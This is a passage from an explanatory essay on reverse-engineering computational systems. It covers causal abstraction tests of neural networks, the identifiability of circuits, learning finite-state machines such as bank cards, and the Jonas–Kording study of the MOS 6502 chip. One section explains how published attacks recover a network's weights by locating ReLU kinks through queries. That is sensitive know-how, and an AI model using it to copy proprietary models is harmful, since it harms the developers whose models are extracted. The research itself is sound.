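The minus signs are essential because, with weights of +0.99, the output in the last row would be 1.98, which would wrongly mean no. The subtraction also lets the network handle more than two kinds of object. Suppose a circle is 0, a square is 1 and a triangle is 3. A circle and a square give p = 1, and a circle and a triangle give q = 3. The gap of 2 would by itself mean no, although both pairs are mismatched. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, which correctly means yes.

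To show that the network carries out the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues match B1 with the first two units of the first layer. B1 is 1 if the two units' activations are equal and 0 otherwise. They match B2 with the other two units in the same way, and C with the output. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention can test this. The base here is 0, 0 and 0, 1, for which the answer is no, and the source is 0, 1 and 1, 1. In the algorithm, B1 is 1 for the base and 0 for the source. Replacing the base value of B1 with the source value makes B1 and B2 both 0, so C changes to 1. In the network, the source gives the first two units activations of 0 and 1. Putting these into the base run makes p equal to 1, and q is already 1, so the output falls to 0, which means yes. This is the output the network would give if the objects in the first pair were different,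 although they are the same in the base input.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a larger version with three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for each comparison, and 531,441 ways to replace both comparisons from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agree in every case.

The test can also reject an algorithm that gives only right answers. Imagine a system that computes the answer from all four objects in one step and stores it in D2, which goes straight to the output. It also records in D1 whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. Changing D1 has no effect on the answer, whereas changing B1 always reverses it. So D1 cannot correspond to B1, even though the two always have the same value when nobody interferes.

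### When the units do not line up

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. One unit holds 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and another holds 0.94x₂ − 0.34x₁, which rotates the axes by 20 degrees. An output unit then computes whether both inputs are 1. The first two units together preserve both inputs, but neither represents x₁ or x₂ on its own.

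Replacing a single unit's value in this network gives misleading results. The two units hold 0.34 and 0.94 for inputs 0 and 1, and 1.28 and 0.60 for inputs 1 and 1. An experimenter who wants to change only x1 from 0 to 1 might copy the first unit's value from the second case into the first, which gives 1.28 and 0.94. No input produces that combination, and the network outputs 0 when it should output 1. If the experimenter instead rotates the axes back by 20 degrees, changes x1, and rotates them forward again, both units change and the output is correct.

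In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search finds one by training. It starts with some rotation, performs many interchange interventions, and adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs agree more often with the algorithm's. The network's weights stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues report that the variables of a network that had learned the two-pairs task had to be redescribed before the algorithm could be found in them. Earlier work had found no groups of units that matched B1 and B2 directly, but a rotation revealed variables that behaved like them. They therefore say that a mechanism carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the mechanism after its low-level variables have been redescribed in some reversible way, which they call a translation.

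The definition depends heavily on which translations are allowed. The system that computes the answer in one step passes under a different translation, which keeps D1 as B1 and defines B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. This translation is reversible and always gives the right value for the second pair. But under it, setting B1 to 0 means setting D1 to 0 and also replacing the rule for D2 with one that checks whether the second pair is different. Many people would say that this intervention builds the algorithm into the system instead of finding it there.

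### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. They prove that if any reversible translation within each layer is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
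- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these are easy to accept for large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for standard language models with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding.

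Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations in each layer identify the input. A flexible enough translation can therefore map each input's activations to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After an intervention, it can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Putnam used the same freedom when he grouped the rock's states after the fact, but his mapping covered only one run. The translation here also gives the right results under interchange interventions, so the requirement Chalmers added does not exclude it.

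Such a translation can be proved to exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They tested direct matches to units, rotations, and flexible translations that were reversible neural networks. On a version of the two-pairs task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the comparisons were available. But the flexible translation had nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. Even when the studied network's weights were still random, the most flexible translation was over 80% accurate.

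They also tested Pythia, a set of openly available language models. In one sentence from the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the flexible translations achieved 100% for models of every size when their weights were still random.

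The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these experiments. The most natural explanation is that the translation learned the task itself. A random network still passes on enough information about the sentence for another network to work out who gave what to whom. High accuracy with a flexible translation is therefore weak evidence about the network under study.

Rotations gave more sensible results for the largest of these models. The model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of the rotations roughly followed its progress, coming close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour rotations here, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. In some cases, even rotations scored higher than the network did on the task.

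Geiger and colleagues call the theorem a stronger version of the triviality argument, and note that Sutter and colleagues found the translations strikingly hard to learn. This was true for only one of the three algorithms for the two-pairs task, the one that copies the first object into an inner variable. Every kind of translation had an accuracy of around 50% on that algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues think their flexible translation was too small for it. So difficulty in finding a translation is not a reliable safeguard against triviality.

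### How many explanations fit a small network?

Even without such flexible translations, several explanations can pass the same tests. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every possibility. They trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

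In a neural network, a circuit is a subset of the parts and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. One search used a program that deleted everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether the remaining parts still computed XOR, which they did for 85 circuits. The program then looked for ways to read each unit in those circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or over 45,000 in total.

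Méloux and colleagues began the other search with only two algorithms, both formulas for XOR, and looked for groups of units that perfectly matched a formula's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These searches left out the larger circuits, so the true number of readings is higher. None of the networks had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working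 circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers can exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit. One of its units is a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1, if the cutoff between 0 and 1 is −0.003. If the cutoff is 0.321, the same unit is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. Like the three-voltage device, the unit has three ranges of activation, one for each possible number of 1s among its inputs, so a description that allowed it three values would cover both readings.

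Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. In several of them, the last unit receives one signal that is 1 when the inputs match and another that is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Its rule could be "the first signal is 0" or "the first signal is 0 and the second is 1". These rules disagree only when both signals are 0, which can't happen because the inputs would have to differ and both be 1. The OR and XOR versions of the carry formula are interchangeable for a similar reason.

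The same network also matched four of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tested on it. Two of these are "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These two formulas use the same units and differ only in which value counts as 1. The other two add a redundant step. A programmer would probably consider all four to be variants of one method.

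Still, this is a single example, and it does not remove the problem. Even for one formula, a given step could be in more than one place in the network. The networks were also tiny, and their tasks had only four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there needs to show why. Researchers have already given rival accounts of small networks trained on arithmetic.

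### Narrowing the choice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a single right answer. They hold that a network contains its own explanation, made up of its internal computations, and that researchers should try to extract it. In their view, a good explanation has to match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. But a statement such as "the first pair matches" has to be translated into activations before it can be compared with them, so researchers still have to decide which translations to allow.

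The most common restriction is to allow only rotations and other linear translations, which rules out the trivial matches in the theorem. This is reasonable because every unit starts from a weighted sum, so the rest of the network can easily use information that such a sum can pick out. However, the restriction requires researchers to assume something about how networks store information, which is partly what they wanted to find out.

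The assumption is not always true. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a pattern of activations encodes a symbol and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position. A rotation cannot separate the symbol from its position. They knew of no such case in a large language model trained in the usual way. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations without using rotations.

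Another option is to require that a match also holds for new inputs. In the Pythia experiments, flexible translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, as one would expect if the translations had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues think the best explanations are those that predict behaviour in new situations. For example, a child who really compares two relations should still succeed when arrows replace the faces used in training. They also cite work in which matches found with linear translations helped to predict how language models would handle variations on a task.

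This seems the most useful test, but someone has to decide what counts as new. The same translations passed with new sentences but failed with new names. The test also can't help with a task like XOR, which has only four possible inputs and soon runs out of new ones. Even when there are new cases to try, two different matches may both work on all of them.

Researchers can also prefer the simplest explanation. Geiger and colleagues give some support for this, since networks that generalise well often seem to have learned compact solutions. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than a quite different one. If a network uses a clumsy method, as it may, the simplest description that fits would be wrong about how it works.

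Finally, one can accept several descriptions and choose between them by their usefulness. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network carries out any algorithm that some translation reveals, because the translation shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that many such statements will explain very little.

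Having two descriptions of an adder chip is usually harmless, because both predict the same voltages for every input. For a learned network, researchers normally check only a small sample of inputs. Two descriptions may fit that sample equally well but make different predictions for an input outside it, and their usefulness so far is no reason to believe one over the other.

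## Can a design be inferred from behaviour alone?

An investigator who can intervene on a machine's parts has a great advantage over one who can only use the machine. The mathematician Edward Moore studied the second situation in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He imagined a sealed machine with buttons, lights and a finite number of internal states. The lights depend on the current state, and each button press moves the machine to a state that depends only on the current state and the button. The experimenter presses buttons, watches the lights and tries to work out what the states are and how the buttons change them.

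### Two boxes that look alike

Suppose two boxes each have buttons a and b, one lamp, and a reset switch that returns the box to its starting state. One is a dummy whose lamp never lights. The other is a combination lock with the code abb. The lock has four states: no correct presses, one, two, and open. A wrong press sends it back to the start, and its lamp lights only when it is open.

| Presses after a reset | Dummy | Lock |
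|---|---|---|
| Any one or two | dark | dark |
| aaa, aab, aba, baa, bab, bba or bbb | dark | dark |
| abb | dark | lit |

Someone who tries every sequence of one or two presses will find no difference. Only one of the eight three-press sequences reveals the lock.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no known limit on its number of states. Suppose the longest sequence an experimenter has tried is 1,000 button presses. A machine that counts presses and changes its behaviour only at the 1,001st would have given the same results. It would need more than 1,000 states, but the results don't rule that out.

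If a box is known to have at most n states, an experimenter can determine its behaviour with a finite number of tests. Two such boxes have at most 2n states between them. We can group these states by whether the lamp is on, then repeatedly split any group whose members behave differently after one more press. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will either. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting stops after fewer than 2n presses. Two boxes that differ at all must therefore differ on some sequence shorter than 2n, and an experimenter who tries all of those sequences will find that only one pattern of behaviour fits.

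Inferring a machine's design from its behaviour can take far too long, and Moore used combination locks to show that no method can always avoid this problem. The lock opens only if the most recent presses match the complete code, so each press can test at most one code. A lock with two buttons and a 20-press code has 21 states and 1,048,576 possible codes. An unlucky experimenter would need more than a million presses to open it, and each additional state doubles the number of codes to test.

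### Angluin's algorithm

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can do much better with help from a teacher who knows the machine. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks what the machine does after a particular sequence, which it can find out by resetting the box and pressing the buttons. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis about the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, meaning a sequence for which the hypothesis is wrong.

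*Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) works through an example that also fits a box with a lamp and two buttons, a and b. The lamp is lit whenever each button has been pressed an even number of times since the last reset. Zero is even, so the lamp is lit right after a reset.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses, each column for further presses to try after it, and each cell shows whether the lamp is then lit. If two rows differ in any column, their sequences must lead to different states.

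At first the table has one column, for no further presses, so it has only two kinds of row. The learner proposes a machine with two states, and the teacher replies that bb lights the lamp, which stays dark under the hypothesis. The learner adds b and bb to the table and finds an inconsistency: the rows for a and b are the same, since the lamp is dark after either, but pressing a again lights the lamp only in the first case. The learner therefore adds a column for a. The next hypothesis has three states and fails on abb, which leads in the same way to a column for b. The table now distinguishes four states.

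| Presses so far | No more presses | Then a | Then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | lit | dark | dark |
| a | dark | lit | dark |
| b | dark | dark | lit |
| ab | dark | dark | dark |

The teacher confirms this machine. The words "even" and "odd" appear nowhere in the table, so a person has to notice what the four states have in common.

D'Souza also explains why L* is fast. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so L* needs at most n hypotheses to learn a machine with n states. If the longest counterexample has m presses, the table's size is at most proportional to m²n² + mn³. The running time is therefore polynomial in n and m, whereas the time to open a combination lock doubles with each added state.

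L* can learn combination locks too, but only because the teacher finds the code for it. If the learner has only seen the lamp stay dark, it will propose the dummy box, and the teacher's counterexample will contain the code.

Someone with a real sealed box has no such teacher. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) reports that L* is still the most widely used algorithm of its kind, and that its users approximate the equivalence query by systematic testing. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the W-method, a classic way to choose the tests. Each test begins with presses that lead to a known state of the hypothesis, continues with up to k + 1 arbitrary presses, and ends with presses that tell the states apart. If the real machine has at most k more states than the hypothesis and passes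 every test, the two are guaranteed to agree on inputs of any length.

For the four-state lamp, a test can begin in four ways and end in three. The tester needs at most 36 tests if they assume there are no extra states, but up to 49,140 to allow for ten extra states. So the tester still needs Moore's limit on the number of states, and a higher limit can still require many more tests. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) points out that, without a limit, the learned model is guaranteed to match the machine only on the sequences that someone has tried. Newer algorithms such as L#, which outperforms L*, do not remove this restriction.

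### Learning a bank card

Many real devices have few enough states for this to work well. In *Formal models of bank cards for free*, Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll (2013) applied a version of L* to payment cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British banks. They put the cards in an ordinary reader and gave the learning program 15 commands to send, including one that submits a PIN and several that request approval of a transaction. To approximate the equivalence query, they used 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands, then used the W-method to check for at least one further state.

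The program needed between 855 and 1,695 membership queries per card and reached its final hypothesis in under 20 minutes. The models had between four and eight states. The diagram for Maestro cards in MasterCard's specification has five states, but the learned models of those cards had six or seven. In the specification, a payment terminal can check that the card is genuine any number of times. The Dutch cards allowed this check at most once before a transaction, and the German card required it exactly once.

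None of these differences was a security flaw. D'Souza's slides mention a related project in which Chalupar and colleagues did find one, using a Lego robot they built to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The flaw showed up in a model with just four states, and did not appear in the three-state model of the reader's next version.

People contributed a good deal to the card models. Aarts and colleagues wrote about 300 lines of code to translate between the learning program and the cards, and they always sent the correct PIN because wrong guesses would have blocked the card. They also simplified the diagrams by hand and gave the states names such as "Transaction finished". They acknowledge that the method would miss a deliberate backdoor, since the program tries only the commands it is given. Even a backdoor that used ordinary commands could be hidden behind a long secret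 sequence, like a combination lock.

### When the learner cannot choose the inputs

A learner who only sees random examples can be much worse off. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved this by treating a codebreaker as a learner. In a public-key system such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can still produce any number of examples of correct decryption by encrypting messages she chooses and pairing each encrypted message with the original.

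If a fast learning method could use such examples to predict the last binary digit of the original message slightly more often than chance, it would break RSA, because an earlier theorem shows that this small advantage is enough to recover whole messages. Yet a fairly small circuit can decrypt the messages if it has the secret key. The examples therefore come from a compact mechanism, but even with unlimited access to them, no fast learner can do noticeably better than guessing unless RSA is insecure. Kearns and Valiant extend the result to logical formulas, finite-state machines and a simplified kind of neural network. The results hold whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes.

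This result concerns the hardest cases, so an ordinary device need not be hard to learn, and the bank cards clearly weren't. It also depends on the learner being unable to choose inputs. Kearns and Valiant note that finite-state machines become provably learnable from random examples if the learner can also make membership queries, which test inputs of its choice. The random examples can then replace the equivalence queries.

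### Predicting, copying and recovering the design

Learning a machine from its behaviour sometimes means only predicting its outputs for inputs that are likely to come up. For the lock with a 20-press code, predicting that the lamp will always stay dark is wrong for only about one in a million random 20-press attempts, but it misses the fact that the right code lights the lamp, which is what makes the box a lock.

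A stricter aim is to recover the mechanism up to equivalence, which means finding a machine that gives the same outputs as the original for every possible input. L* finds the smallest such machine if its teacher is reliable, but the original may be built quite differently. For example, the box with the lamp might contain two counters that each run from 0 to 99 and start again, plus a part that checks whether both counts are even. It would then have 10,000 states instead of four, and no sequence of presses would reveal the difference.

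The most ambitious aim is to recover the algorithm the designer chose. Two standard methods of sorting numbers show why outputs alone cannot identify it. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, comparing it with the largest first. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both turn 5, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 4, 5, and they give identical results for every other list of numbers, so no amount of testing could tell them apart by their outputs.

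A stopwatch could. For a list of 1,000 different numbers, the two methods need roughly these numbers of comparisons:

| Order of the list | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 999 | 5,000 |
| Shuffled | 250,000 | 8,700 |
| Reversed | 499,500 | 5,000 |

A program that is very quick on sorted lists and very slow on reversed ones is unlikely to be using merge sort, but it isn't necessarily using insertion sort. Bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, can make exactly as many comparisons as insertion sort on sorted and reversed lists, so only shuffled lists would distinguish the two. Timing is good for ruling out candidates that the experimenter has already thought of. Most interfaces, like that of IBM's System/360, don't specify timing, so a designer is free to disguise it by adding delays.

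Errors can also be informative. A child who says that 52 − 17 is 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, while correct answers would have revealed nothing about the method. If a sorting program crashes three quarters of the way through, the list it leaves behind will have one long sorted stretch if it used insertion sort and several separate ones if it used merge sort. One application on the Dutch bank cards always refused a certain command, but with two different error codes. It used one of the codes in exactly the states in which the other application on the card would have accepted the command. Aarts and colleagues only report this pattern, but it suggests that the two applications were based on the same code.

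### Copying a neural network through its outputs

A neural network's numerical outputs can carry much more information than a lamp. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that, for one type of network, the outputs determine the number of units and all the weights, apart from trivial changes such as swapping two units. Cryptographers have since developed practical methods of recovering weights, mostly for networks whose units are ReLUs, which replace negative totals with zero.

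The methods work because a ReLU leaves a kink in the output. Suppose a unit computes 2x + y − 4, replaces negative totals with zero, and passes the result to the output with a weight of 3. The output stays at 0 until 2x + y reaches 4. After that, it rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x and by 3 for each increase of 1 in y. An attacker who measures those slopes and finds the kink can conclude that x has twice the weight of y and that the offset is −4 times the weight of y. The overall scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect the output.

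In a larger network, each unit adds its own kinks, and the output follows a straight line between them. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues used this to recover networks one layer at a time. For each layer, they first found the weights up to their sign, then found the sign separately, because a unit that switches on at a kink can bend the output the same way as one that switches off there. Once they knew a layer, they could calculate its output and start on the next. They recovered a network with 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using about three million queries, but the method did not get beyond about three layers.

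Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method could fail in deeper layers, for instance by mistaking a kink from a later layer for one from the layer under attack. After correcting this and other problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units, trained on small pictures. The copy's outputs were within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. One of these networks has 3,072 inputs, so it has about 25,000 weights, nearly all in the first layer.

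Language models are vastly larger and more complicated in structure, so this attack is a long way from copying a chatbot. It also assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, can submit any input, and sees the raw outputs, calculated with 64-bit precision. Many services return much less, sometimes only the most likely category.

Liu and colleagues distinguish between a copy that does well at the same task and one that reproduces the original's outputs, right or wrong. They aim for the second, which for a neural network means recovery up to equivalence. An attacker who succeeds has roughly the same file of weights that the developers already had. The attacker can then run the copy, look at its activations and intervene on them, but the file explains no more about the network than it did for the developers.

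If an attacker could feed fractions as well as 0s and 1s to the hand-built network that computes the carry of a full adder, the kinks in its output would reveal its weights, up to scale. The attacker would still have to recognise that the output is a carry. The developers of a trained network may never have recognised what their own network computes, and being able to see every part of it does not guarantee that anyone can.

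## What did the methods of neuroscience reveal about a microprocessor?

Biologists can see many of the parts of a cell, but they have no design to compare them with. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) wondered whether their usual methods worked. He recalled a mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, and chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

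He imagines biologists who know only that a radio should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove one component at a time. Someone eventually finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that selects between the two objects, which an engineer would presumably recognise as aerials.

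With a full catalogue of the parts and the effects of removing them, these biologists could replace a component that had visibly burned out, but they could not repair a radio with badly tuned components, because tuning doesn't change how a component looks or what it connects to. An engineer could repair it, and Lazebnik attributes this to the standard, quantitative language engineers use to describe circuits, which lets them recognise a familiar unit such as an amplifier in a device they have never seen.

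In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a researcher collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with faulty video, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. She learns that video needs the card, but not how a computer works. Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this kind of thought experiment into a real one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

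### The chip

The microprocessor studied was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that, with its close variants, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already recovered its circuit from the chip. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and traced the wires and transistors in the resulting 72 images, partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a netlist, a complete list of the chip's components and connections, with 3,510 transistors. Another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, did not show up in the images, so the group inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

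A simulator based on the netlist gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and it is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow and had no joystick, so nobody played the games, and the recordings cover only about the first ten seconds after each one starts.

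In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that he wanted a system people already understood because neuroscientists can't test their methods without suitable data, and can't tell whether their data are suitable without methods they trust. The chip should also be easier to study than a brain, because it is far smaller, its behaviour is not random, and experimenters can change anything in it.

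Jonas and Kording describe what they would consider a satisfying understanding of the processor. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that turn other parts on and off. Those parts move numbers between registers or send them through an arithmetic unit, which contains an eight-bit adder. The adder breaks down into full adders, then gates, then transistors. Engineers can name the modules at each level and explain how their outputs depend on their inputs. A good method would at least lead towards such a description.

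### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording studied the wiring first. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes their program for sorting neurons into types by their positions and connections. They also applied it to the part of the 6502 that contains the registers X, Y and S. One of the resulting groups contained the transistors that store bits. Two others consisted mostly of transistors in NOT gates, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

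A program sorted the chip's transistors into groups, which in 2014 counted as a success. Three years later, Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive", because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups do not explain how the chip works. Both assessments seem fair. The groups match real differences in the design, but the program didn't label them, and identifying one as storage required the original schematics.

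Jonas and Kording then tried lesions, the deliberate counterpart of studying patients with brain injuries. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and counted a game as disabled if the console never drew the game's first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |

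(These add up to 3,511, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as those of a full adder, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Suppose lesioning one transistor leaves a carry wire stuck at 0, so that the adder never carries from the fours column to the eights. A game that adds 6 and 7 will get 5, but a game that adds 2 and 1 will still get 3. If only the first game crashes, the transistor will look specific to it. Testing another game, or a later scene in the same game, could give a different list of transistors that look game-specific.

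The lesions show which transistors a game needs in order to start, but not what a transistor does in an undamaged chip. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction for neural networks. It treats the effects of damage as a stress test rather than as evidence of a part's normal function, partly because damage can put a network into states unlike any that occurred in training.

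### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists also study neurons by recording when they fire. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors fired much more often at certain levels of brightness. The paper shows five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their firing probably varied with brightness because both differ between stages of the game. For example, if a game draws mostly dark pixels while it sets up the score, any transistor active in setting up the score will seem to respond to dark pixels.

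They then looked for patterns in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs had little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors switch independently was very bad at predicting how many would switch at once. An XOR gate shows how weak pairwise correlations can hide a strong dependence. If its two inputs are random, the output is uncorrelated with either of them, but the two together determine it completely. Researchers have also found weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination in neurons, and hoped these patterns would show how neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics, even though its interactions are very simple.

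Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of thousands of cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these recordings by averaging transistor switching within each of several regions of the chip. The averages looked quite like brain signals, and each region had its own rhythms. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about where information goes, although some neuroscientists think similar rhythms in the brain are a clue to how its regions compute and communicate.

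Granger causality, a test of whether one signal helps to predict another, was also applied to the regional averages. If the past activity of regions X and Y together predicts Y better than Y's past alone, the analyst draws an arrow from X to Y. In the table, the accumulator is the register that receives the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts about those results, such as whether the last one was zero.

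| Result of the test | According to the design |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | True |
| The registers affect the accumulator | True |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | False, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers (Pitfall) | False, it does |

Two regions that respond to the same instruction can have related activity without affecting each other, and this may have happened in the decoder. Someone without the chip's design could not have told the true results from the false ones.

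The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Matrix factorisation looks for a few shared signals that can be combined to approximate the activity of every transistor:

X ≈ WH

Here, X holds the activity of each transistor at each moment, H holds the shared signals over time, and W holds the strength with which each transistor follows each signal. No number in W or H can be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six shared signals because six gave the results easiest to interpret, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the clock, which times the processor's steps. Another followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

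These matches are correct and concern important parts of the design. But the investigators could recognise them only because they had a list of known signals. Someone who has discovered that the chip has a clock and uses a memory still doesn't know that it follows instructions or can add.

The data included the adder's transistors. They were among those the lesions disabled, and their switching contributed to the regional rhythms and was synchronized with the clock. But none of the methods could group those transistors into a unit and test its outputs for each combination of inputs, so more data of the same kind would not have revealed that the unit adds. Bradley Love had made a similar point about his imaginary scanner that records every neuron.

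### Were these the right experiments?

SelfAwarePatterns' 2017 blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* objects that the lesion study mixes up two abstraction layers. The games are software, and the 6502 is a general-purpose machine that can run any program written for it. The post suggests damaging the chip and checking which of its general computing abilities are lost. A reader's comment gives the example of an ordinary computer running a neural network that recognises cats. The computer uses the same transistors to simulate one unit after another, so breaking a transistor could affect every unit. To imitate the loss of a neuron, an experimenter should delete a unit from the software.

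The objection is correct about the lesions, and Jonas and Kording concede much of it. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running. They also accept that they recorded only the start of each game, so the data don't show many of the chip's abilities. But choosing an experiment suited to the chip's layers requires some knowledge of those layers. Someone who found a 6502 and didn't know about software might well study it by watching it run games.

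Jonas has argued that we can't rule out a software layer in the brain. SelfAwarePatterns replies that injuries to particular brain regions very often remove particular abilities, which is not what happened with the chip's transistors. This is a good reason to expect lesions to be more informative in brains, at least for finding out where something happens. Jonas and Kording don't count knowing where something happens as understanding it. Destroying the console's whole graphics chip might show that graphics depend on it, but not how it produces them.

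Another difference, according to Benster in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is that a damaged computer tends either to crash or to run normally, whereas brain damage often changes behaviour subtly. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed cells in an area of the zebrafish larva's brain that researchers associated with swimming and posture, the fish swam more often. The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game's first frame appeared, so a game with a subtle fault would have counted as unharmed.

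Benster also suggests a better experiment, which is to control small groups of parts instead of breaking them. An investigator could set the voltages on a single transistor and measure the result, then do the same for a few connected transistors and discover AND and XOR, and then move on to an adder. Combined with the netlist, the results might produce a hierarchical description that would satisfy an engineer. This would probably work on the 6502, since engineers have recovered designs from netlists before. But the investigator has to know which parts to group. There are about 7.2 billion ways to choose just three of the 3,510 transistors, so the search depends on the netlist and on some idea of what a module looks like. Benster accepts that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy can summarise the brain at all.

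Jonas and Kording say much the same about their own study. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They blame neuroscientists' current approaches, and do not claim that a neuroscientist could never understand a chip. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) takes their results as a sign that the field needs a formal definition of success, and proposes one based on minimal interventions.

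The study's implications for brains are less clear. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors, but they see little reason to think the methods would be more meaningful on a brain, which also has many modules, and rhythms that may act as clocks. A method could still fail on a chip because it relies on an assumption that is true only of brains, but its users would then have to identify that assumption and show that it holds.

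### Testing methods on systems with known answers

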